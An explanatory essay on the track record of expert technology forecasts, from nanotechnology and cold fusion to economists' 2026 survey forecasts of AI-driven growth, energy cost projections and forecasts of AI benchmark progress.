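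Smalley showed that one design for a molecular assembler, a machine with a finger for every atom, would fail, and Drexler agreed. Smalley also made a good case that nobody knew how to build an assembler. But to conclude that such machines are "simply not possible in our world", he needed a physical law that ruled them out, and he didn't provide one. He even took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him. Drexler's claim that his analysis had survived a decade of scrutiny was also weak evidence, because hardly anyone had tested it in a laboratory.

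In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question at the request of Congress and endorsed neither side. Its report, *A Matter of Size*, found that theorists could calculate what such manufacturing systems might do, but nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency they would eventually reach. It recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to physical results.

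Researchers have since built pieces of what Drexler described. In 2008 a team in Japan used the tip of a probe microscope to swap single tin and silicon atoms on a surface at room temperature, writing the letters "Si". The sticky-fingers problem therefore doesn't prevent every such operation. In 2013 chemists in Manchester reported a molecular machine in which a ring moves along a rod and joins amino acids in a fixed order, as a ribosome does, though far more slowly and only a few at a time. After two decades, nobody has built a nanofactory or a general-purpose assembler. Smalley would have expected this, but it also fits Drexler's view that building one would take a large, coordinated engineering programme, which no government has paid for.

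### When the sceptics were right

In March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which is made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The deuterium soaked into a palladium electrode, and they reported more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could produce.

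Most nuclear physicists didn't believe Fleischmann and Pons's claim of fusion, for two reasons. First, deuterium nuclei repel each other strongly. A calculation published in 1989 put the fusion rate in an ordinary deuterium molecule at about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁴ per second, or a few fusions a year in a mass of deuterium as large as the Sun. Second, about half of all deuterium fusions release a neutron, so one watt of fusion heat should come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone in the room, but Fleischmann and Pons had reported millions of times fewer.

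No physical law strictly ruled out Fleischmann and Pons's result. In 1956, physicists had observed fusion in liquid hydrogen at about −250 °C, where short-lived particles called muons pulled the nuclei together. Fleischmann and Pons suggested that an unknown nuclear process was occurring in the palladium. But the sceptics had made a prediction that others could check. Many laboratories looked for the heat and the radiation, and most found neither. By November 1989, a panel for the US Department of Energy had concluded that there was no convincing evidence of a useful source of energy.

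The scepticism of 1989 about cold fusion has held for more than 35 years. From 2015 Google paid about 30 researchers to look for the effect again with better instruments. In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (*Nature*, 2019), Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues reported no evidence of it. They also found it very hard to pack palladium with as much deuterium as some versions of the claim require, so they couldn't exclude every version. In 2025 Berlinguette's group raised the rate of fusion by about 15% by loading palladium with deuterium, but they were also bombarding the metal with deuterium ions, and the apparatus used vastly more energy than it released.

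### Why anecdotes give no error rate

Clarke concluded from his cases that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says that something is impossible "is very probably wrong", a rule now known as Clarke's first law. In his open letter, Drexler reminded Smalley that he had once said much the same. But Clarke had set out to collect failures, so his cases can't show how often experts are wrong.

Suppose experts have dismissed 1,000 technologies. The table compares a world in which they were wrong 5% of the time with one in which they were wrong half the time.

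| | 5% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dismissals | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong dismissals that writers retell | 25 | 25 |
| Right dismissals | 950 | 500 |
| Right dismissals that writers retell | 5 | 5 |
| Share of retold dismissals that were wrong | 83% | 83% |

A reader would find the same 30 stories in both worlds and could learn nothing from them about the experts' true record.

Newcomb's case shows that people remember experts' wrong verdicts of impossibility better than their correct ones. His 1901 article dismissed both the flying machine and a scheme, funded by Congress, to make rain in Texas by setting off explosives in the sky. He compared the rainmaking scheme to raising the tide in New York Harbor with dynamite. He was right about it, but hardly anyone remembers that. His verdict on flight was already a standing joke by 1911, when Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New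 York Flight* opened by quoting it.

Time adds to the imbalance, because a single success refutes "this is impossible", but if the technology never appears, the expert is never proved right on any particular date. Dismissals with a time limit would be easier to score if experts stated the limit clearly. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was impossible "for many years". Clarke counts this among the failures of nerve. The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile successfully in 1957, but people could disagree about whether twelve years is "many". To estimate an error rate, a researcher would have to gather dismissals without knowing how they turned out, fix the deadlines in advance, and separate the experts who cited a law of nature from those who knew of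 no method or had found a fault in one design.

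## How do economists forecast the effects of AI that outperforms people?

Few economists call advanced AI impossible, but when asked in a survey to assume that it exists, most forecast an economy that grows somewhat faster than today's but is otherwise similar. They may be right, since electricity and computers also took decades to raise productivity. Or they may be underestimating AI's effects by treating a new kind of machine like earlier ones.

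*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, provides the most detailed evidence. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The questions took eight hours to answer on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

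The final sample contains about 2.5% of the 4,866 experts the researchers invited. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and region made little difference. Only two participants came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates.

### The "rapid" scenario

Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI can compete with and even outdo "the best human minds and workers". Automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. "No human freelance software engineer can outperform AI", and neither can any human customer service, paralegal or administrative worker. One AI agent writes a prize-winning novel and negotiates the film contract, while others run the publishing company and the film studio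 with the skill of highly competent chief executives. Robots can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

The paper's abstract summarises this as AI that surpasses people at "many cognitive and physical tasks", a milder description than participants read. An ability counted only if the AI was reliable and cost no more to run than a human professional's salary in 2025. The scenarios described what AI could do, and participants had to judge how widely people would use it.

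On average, economists gave a 14% chance that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose this scenario as the best match to reality. AI experts gave it 16%, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%.

### What the groups expect

The table gives each group's median forecasts, first with no assumption about AI and then assuming the rapid scenario. Growth is the yearly change in inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. Participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, now about 62%.

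| | Growth, 2045–49 | Growth if rapid | Participation, 2050 | Participation if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The paper's headline figure of about 4% growth is the median forecast of economists and AI experts combined. The American economy grew that fast on average from 1951 to 1973, although the population was also growing faster then. Economists expect labour force participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progresses slowly, so Karger and colleagues attribute a little over half of the forecast fall to AI, or about 10 million jobs.

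Forecasts vary more within each group than between the groups. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10% a year in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, and another quarter expected about 3% or less. Economists agreed more closely, but 23% expected at least 5% growth even before 2030. That minority put labour force participation in 2050 at 46.6%, while the other economists put it at 58%. Individual economists were also unsure of their figures. The median economist saw a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would fall below 1% and a 10% chance that it would exceed 7%.

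### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which splits the spread of all the forecasts into parts with different causes. Suppose you pick a forecaster I at random, then draw a scenario R (rapid or not) and a growth rate Y from that person's beliefs. The variance of Y is

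V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + V(E[Y | R]).

The first term is each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and the second is disagreement between people about growth in the same scenario. The third comes from the difference in average growth between the scenarios. It has two parts, because people are unsure which scenario will happen and disagree about how likely each one is.

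The paper illustrates the method with two invented forecasters. One gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects 8% growth in it and 2% otherwise. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth in it and 2.4% otherwise. The table compares this example with the economists' real forecasts for 2025–29.

| Source of variance | Economists | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 7.8% |
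| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 3.1% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 78% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 11% |

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists about the effects of AI accounts for about fifty times as much variance as disagreement about its arrival. The pattern was similar for labour force participation, unemployment, income and wealth.

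The 0.3% is small partly because the economists expected AI to matter so little. Disagreement about arrival contributes

(difference in average growth between the scenarios)² × (variance of the probabilities people give to the rapid scenario).

The difference is 5.4 percentage points in the invented example but only about one point in the economists' forecasts, as estimated from the published shares. Because the difference is squared, the same disagreement about probabilities counts for roughly thirty times less in the economists' forecasts. If the economists had expected rapid AI to transform growth, their disagreement about its arrival would have mattered far more. The decomposition therefore reflects their existing view that the effects are modest, and it can't show that this view is right.

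It also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of the two is likelier counts as disagreement about effects. That probably explains only about two of the 16 points, because the economists' growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 points. Participants may also have imagined different versions of the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues accept this, but think the written explanations were too similar for it to matter much.

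Simpler comparisons support their conclusion. Economists who thought the rapid scenario relatively likely expected 3.3% growth in it by 2030, and the rest expected 3.5%. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but forecast only slightly higher growth in the late 2040s (4.0%).

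### Do the forecasts fit the scenario?

The forecasts fit each other well. Weighting the economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–29 by their average probabilities for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5,

which is also their median forecast with no assumption about AI. Some of this agreement is due to screening. The researchers asked experts to reconsider when their overall forecast lay outside the range of their forecasts for the three scenarios, and excluded the answer if they left it there.

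It is harder to tell whether the forecasts fit the scenario, partly because of the dates. The scenario describes the end of 2030, but the first growth question covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030, before AI has to reach that level, so modest answers are reasonable. The second question covers 2045 to 2049, and nobody forecast growth for the fifteen years in between. An economist who expected a boom in the 2030s that ended by 2045 could have given 3.5% for the later period. One participant wrote that growth would slow once industries had finished adopting the technology.

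A hidden boom doesn't fit the other forecasts, though. It would still affect participation and income in 2050, but the median economist expected the typical household to earn $100,000 that year in the rapid scenario, only 24% more than in 2023 after inflation. Incomes could be that low after a boom only if nearly all the gains went to the rich.

The job forecasts are the hardest to reconcile with the rapid-progress scenario, in which AI outperforms every freelance programmer and manages companies. Business and analytical workers now make up 20.4% of the labour force. Under this scenario, economists expected them still to make up about 20% in 2050, while AI experts expected 18% and superforecasters 16%. Economists also ranked occupations by expected job growth up to 2030, and their answers for the rapid scenario were statistically indistinguishable from those given with no assumption about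 AI.

### The case for modest growth

Economists mostly cited slow adoption in their written explanations. One pointed out that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some added that GDP excludes part of what AI provides, since a free chatbot answer adds nothing to sales.

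Delay is one reason growth might not rise soon, and *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, gives a reason it might stay modest. If people need both the things machines do well and the things they do badly, the things machines do badly limit the whole economy. As automated products become cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on everything else, where productivity has hardly improved.

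Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each producing one unit of either goods or care a year. People always want one unit of care with each unit of goods. Machines then make the goods workers ten times as productive, and later a hundred times.

| Productivity in goods | Workers in goods | Workers in care | Units of each produced | Share of spending on care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
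| 10 | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 99% |

The first tenfold improvement raises output by 82%, and the second by only 9%. If each takes twenty years, growth falls from 3.0% a year to 0.4%. Even infinitely productive machines could only double the original output, because people still have to provide the care.

The economists' forecasts follow this pattern. In the rapid scenario, they expected care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57%, and manual jobs in factories and construction to shrink from 13% to 8%.

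But the limit depends heavily on how much work is left for people. If machines did 90% of the work instead of half, output could rise tenfold, or 9.6% a year over 25 years. If they did 99%, it could rise a hundredfold, or 20% a year. The example also exaggerates the bottleneck because it doesn't let people choose more goods and less care when goods become cheap. An economist who forecasts 3.5% growth because of a bottleneck has to explain what still limits output when robots can work in any home and AI can run a company. It might be work that people want a person to do, legal limits on machines, or scarce energy and land. Slow adoption could also hold growth down for a while, but it would have to last a long time to do so in the late 2040s.

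### The case for explosive growth

In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the 2026 survey, Tom Davidson examined whether advanced AI could raise economic growth about tenfold, to around 30% a year. His argument starts from the fact that when today's economy gets richer, it can build more machines but not more workers. If machines can replace workers, the economy can expand its workforce by building more machines.

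Suppose each machine worker costs c to build and earns y a year after running costs, its owners reinvest a share s of the earnings, and a share d of the machines wear out each year. The number of machines grows at the rate

s × y/c − d.

If owners reinvest 40% of what their machines earn and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the number of machines grows by 30% a year when each earns back its cost in one year. If that takes five years, the number shrinks by 2% a year, because reinvestment doesn't replace all the machines that wear out. The rapid scenario is compatible with either result. It allows an AI to cost as much to run as a human salary, in which case replacing a worker would leave almost nothing to reinvest. But computing would probably be much cheaper by the late 2040s.

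Research could speed growth up further. Everyone can use a new idea at once, so an economy that doubles its workers, machines and researchers can more than double its output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that a scalable AI workforce would restore these increasing returns. More output would pay for more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output again. If the first doubling of the economy took twenty years and each later one took half as long as the one before, an endless series of doublings would fit into forty years (20 + 10 + 5 + …). Some resource would run out before that happened, but growth could become very fast first.

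Economists reply that ideas have been getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that keeping up the rate of progress in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A huge AI workforce could overcome this for a time, but research also has bottlenecks that more intelligence can't remove. For example, it can't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

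In another well-known reply, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to Karger and colleagues. He assumed what he considered realistic adoption in the near term, so his estimate doesn't cover machines that outperform people at most work. Karger and colleagues note that Acemoglu and the theorists of explosive growth partly agree about the mechanisms but apply them to different kinds of AI.

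The two sides also share much of their mathematics. Aghion, Jones and Jones, whose bottleneck argument supports modest forecasts, showed in the same chapter that growth can keep accelerating if machines take over every task in production. The two sides differ over whether production will still need something that machines can't do or that nobody can produce quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They conclude that none decisively rules it out, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100, provided that someone develops AI able to replace most human labour.

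### Caution or habit?

Economists might have forecast 3.5% because they judged that bottlenecks would continue to limit growth, or because they started from past growth of about 2.5% and added a little. Karger and colleagues suspect that the second reason explains some of the result. The survey displayed charts of past data prominently, and they accept that participants may have stayed too close to those data. The nearly constant share of business and analytical jobs also suggests this. Staying close to past data may be a mental set, like that of the chess players who kept to a familiar line.

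The other evidence is mixed. Superforecasters, most of whom presumably have no training in economics, gave a similar median of 4.0%, so economic training alone probably doesn't explain the low figures. But the superforecasters saw the same charts as the economists, and good forecasters usually start from past rates. The economists' wide ranges show that they didn't simply extend the past trend. Many also gave specific reasons for expecting delay, but they could have thought of those reasons either before or after choosing a number.

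The survey can't separate the two explanations, because both would lead to roughly the same forecasts. Showing the charts to a random half of participants would reveal how much the charts affect their forecasts. Researchers could also ask economists to assume that companies adopt the technology quickly and that energy is plentiful. Forecasts based on bottlenecks should then rise sharply, while those based on habit should barely change.

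Waiting for the outcome may not settle the question either, because a forecast that assumes the rapid scenario can be checked only if that scenario happens, and the economists gave it a 14% chance.

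## How accurate have expert forecasts of new technology been?

It is too early to score the economists' forecasts for the late 2040s, but many older forecasts can now be checked. Philip Tetlock's long-term record of forecasts about politics and economics is the most careful. Other researchers have reviewed lists of technologies that experts expected by 2000 or 2020, old estimates of energy costs, and recent forecasts about AI.

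### Political experts and simple rules

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and followed the results for almost 20 years. The behavioural economist Jason Collins gives typical questions in a piece also called *Expert Political judgment*. An expert might rate the chances that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or that economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25%, or in between.

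The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, which is right a third of the time when there are three possible answers. Simple rules that extended the recent trend beat the experts, and statistical models did better still.

Overconfidence can make a knowledgeable expert score worse than someone who is guessing. Suppose an expert chooses among three answers and is right half the time, but always gives her choice 80% and the other two 10% each. Her squared errors over the three answers add up to 0.06 when she is right and 1.46 when she is wrong, for an average of 0.76. Lower scores are better, and a guesser who gives every answer a third scores 0.67. If the expert had given her choice 50% and the others 25% each, she would have scored 0.63 and beaten the guesser with the same knowledge.

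In Tetlock's study, experts who drew on many ideas ("foxes") forecast more accurately than experts who relied on one big theory ("hedgehogs"), but less accurately than the study's statistical models. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialty, perhaps because knowing more helped them fit any news into their theory.

Luke Muehlhauser of the foundation Open Philanthropy checked the claim, often attributed to Tetlock's 2005 book, that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he writes that accuracy did fall towards chance, but by less than he had assumed. Most of the forecasts that Tetlock called long-term looked only three to five years ahead, and few of the ten-year ones had come due by 2005.

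In *Superforecasting*, Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) think a company would gain little from training its staff's judgement to forecast the next game-changing technology. They consider its arrival too hard to predict, like the pattern of clouds on a given day.

### Technologies expected by 2000 and 2020

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight technologists and futurists rated each one on a scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" They judged about 45% to be good forecasts that had come true in time. The best included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives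 were among the worst.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more than 45 successes. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims on the list, but it isn't obvious that they meant this as a probability. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, found a clue in a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They rated these as even bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between about 17% and 83%. The innovations on the main list should therefore have had more than 83% each. At 83%, the list gets a Brier score of

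0.45 × 0.17² + 0.55 × 0.83² ≈ 0.39,

while answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, but half or fewer in every other field. Albright suggests that computing capabilities were already rising steadily and costs falling in 1967, so forecasters could extend those trends.

The economist John Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that projecting the pace of the 1960s forward would have overestimated progress in materials, transport, drugs and daily life, and underestimated it in electronics. This is compatible with Albright's 80% figure, because a forecast that something will exist by 2000 counts as correct even if it arrives in 1980. Some forecasts also failed for reasons that had little to do with engineering. Kay notes that fully automated shops were feasible by 1998,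 but nobody wanted them.

Expert forecasts did better in a later study of military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a tested and working system, and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

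Information technology again did better than machinery.

| Type of forecast | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensors and information gathering | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 0.50 |

The three information categories averaged 0.87 and the four physical ones 0.65, a difference too large to be due to chance. The 0.76 is harder to interpret, because some of the forecasts were easy. One was that a drone would carry a laser to mark targets, which the US Army's Aquila drone had already done in tests in the 1980s. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasts' original caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available".

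Their most serious reservation is that they counted only what the forecasters had predicted, so missing an important weapon altogether didn't lower a forecaster's score. Albright's count has the same gap, and a missed technology may matter more than a false alarm to anyone preparing for the future.

### Why the scores disagree

Fye and colleagues (2013) found much lower accuracy than Kott and Perconti. In their collection, 38 to 39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14% of longer ones. But they counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1996 for 2020 looked 24 years ahead, so the event had to happen between about 2013 and 2027. If the technology appeared in 2008, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as fully correct, and Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure.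 If it appeared in 2024, the verdicts would be reversed.

Much of the gap between 76% and 14% may therefore come from the difference between predicting that something will exist and predicting when. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, but that more of the events predicted by experts eventually happened. Experts may be better at predicting what will happen than when it will happen.

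Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from such collections how far Open Philanthropy could rely on its own long-range forecasts, but concluded that they showed very little. Many of the old forecasts were too vague to judge. Forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, and "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, without saying what would count as reliable or how a machine would show a high IQ. The precise forecasts were mostly about quantities that somebody already measured every year, such as the world's population or the fuel economy of cars, and these forecasts are the least informative about inventions.

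Even where the wording was clear, the forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There was also usually no baseline to compare the forecasts with, such as a poll of educated people at the time. Muehlhauser adds that, as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises checked the forecasts later, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. He commissioned a follow-up to the 2013 study from the same researchers, and found it difficult to learn from as well.

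### The price of energy

Energy cost forecasts avoid most of these problems because experts have given dated, numerical ranges and the actual costs are on record. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' earlier forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from two simple models that used only data available at the time.

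One model, known as Moore's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The other, Wright's law, assumes that it falls by a fixed percentage r each time total production doubles. After n doublings, the cost is

starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ.

If the cost of a solar panel falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles, a panel that costs $100 will cost $64 after two doublings and about $41 after four. Anyone using Wright's law to predict the cost in a given year therefore also has to forecast production.

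The actual costs fell within the models' ranges much more often than within the experts' ranges. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, reports that the models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges tended to be narrower, the same fault that Tversky and Kahneman described in people who had to give a range that should contain the truth 98% of the time.

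Both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because governments and markets changed the whole energy sector in those years. For example, if a subsidy led to two more doublings of production than expected, a cost forecast from Wright's law would be too high even if the law held perfectly. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers one period and that the six technologies are correlated. A single push towards clean energy could have produced most of the errors.

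Forecasts of solar costs have continued to be too high. According to pv magazine, a trade publication, researchers found that today's prices already match about half of the published projections for 2050. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, although solar costs have fallen that fast. Fear of ridicule may explain the experts' caution, but it doesn't explain why the models were too pessimistic as well.

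Forecasters still need judgement when they use models. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that equally defensible versions of the learning model can give very different projections even with the same learning rate. A technology that nobody has built also has no production record for a model to extend.

Experts may be more useful for forecasting the cost of a new technology if researchers ask them about its design instead of its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which specialists rated how complex each component was and how much it had to be customised. The researchers then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar power and onshore wind, the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs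 by 83 to 100%.

Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, propose a different remedy, in which technical specialists and people who understand adoption and public policy take turns revising their judgements in light of the other group's. Technical specialists can miss influences outside their field. For example, an engineer who knows solar cells well may not think of a foreign subsidy that doubles the market. The proposal rests on a pilot study, and no one will know whether it improves accuracy until forecasts made this way can be checked against outcomes.

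### Forecasts of AI

Statistical records of AI forecasts are shorter. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, started a series of contests in which experienced forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests, for June 2022 and later dates. When they answered, the best score on MATH, a set of school competition problems, was 6.9%. Their median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberately distorted pictures, where the best score hardly changed. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on mathematics than the forecasters did.

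AI researchers have also underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, the median forecast for when a machine would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard contest for North American undergraduates, was about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The model had far more computation than a student could match in six hours, but the 2050 forecast was clearly much too late. High scores on FrontierMath, a collection of problems that can take specialists days, came a little later. In September 2026 the technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

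The same researchers were too hopeful about robots. They expected one to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. That year a team from Berkeley and Karlsruhe announced a record for a two-armed robot, which folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, whereas a shop assistant folds one in seconds. As with the military forecasts, specialists expected too much from machines that handle physical objects. Unlike Kahn and Wiener, they were also badly wrong about information technology, where they expected too little.

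Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people for predictions about the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, analysed the results.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: real programming tasks | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
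| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and Epoch AI considers the benchmark forecasts mostly right. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on the programming tasks. About two-thirds of the ranked forecasters had the advantage of answering after this announcement.

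The programming forecast may have been too high partly because some of the test's problems were faulty. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% were faulty. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a program that solved everything correctly might have scored only about 84%.

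Epoch AI found the error on revenue the most striking result. Respondents forecast only about half the actual revenue, even though half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the true total gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8 times.

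Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The median forecasts' Brier scores average 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

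Most respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less, so they weren't a panel of senior scientists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes more senior people, but AI nearly reached one of its year-end forecasts within weeks. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey on the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The record, kept by the research organisation METR, was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model that reached 3.1 hours.

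A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months would mean doubling about every seven months. METR had reported in January that the corresponding record at a 50% success rate had doubled about every three months since 2024. The two records may grow at different speeds, but the experts seem to have expected a slowdown. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute concludes that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

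### A tournament on human extinction

The same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants first answered alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups, and later in mixed teams. Finally, participants read another team's arguments.

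Hardly anyone changed their mind during months of paid argument, and the two groups remained far apart. The median expert gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the specialists in AI risk gave 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%.

Nobody can score those answers, but by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the largest surprises were in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

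| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' Brier scores average 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But the four results aren't independent, since a forecaster who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve would get all four wrong.

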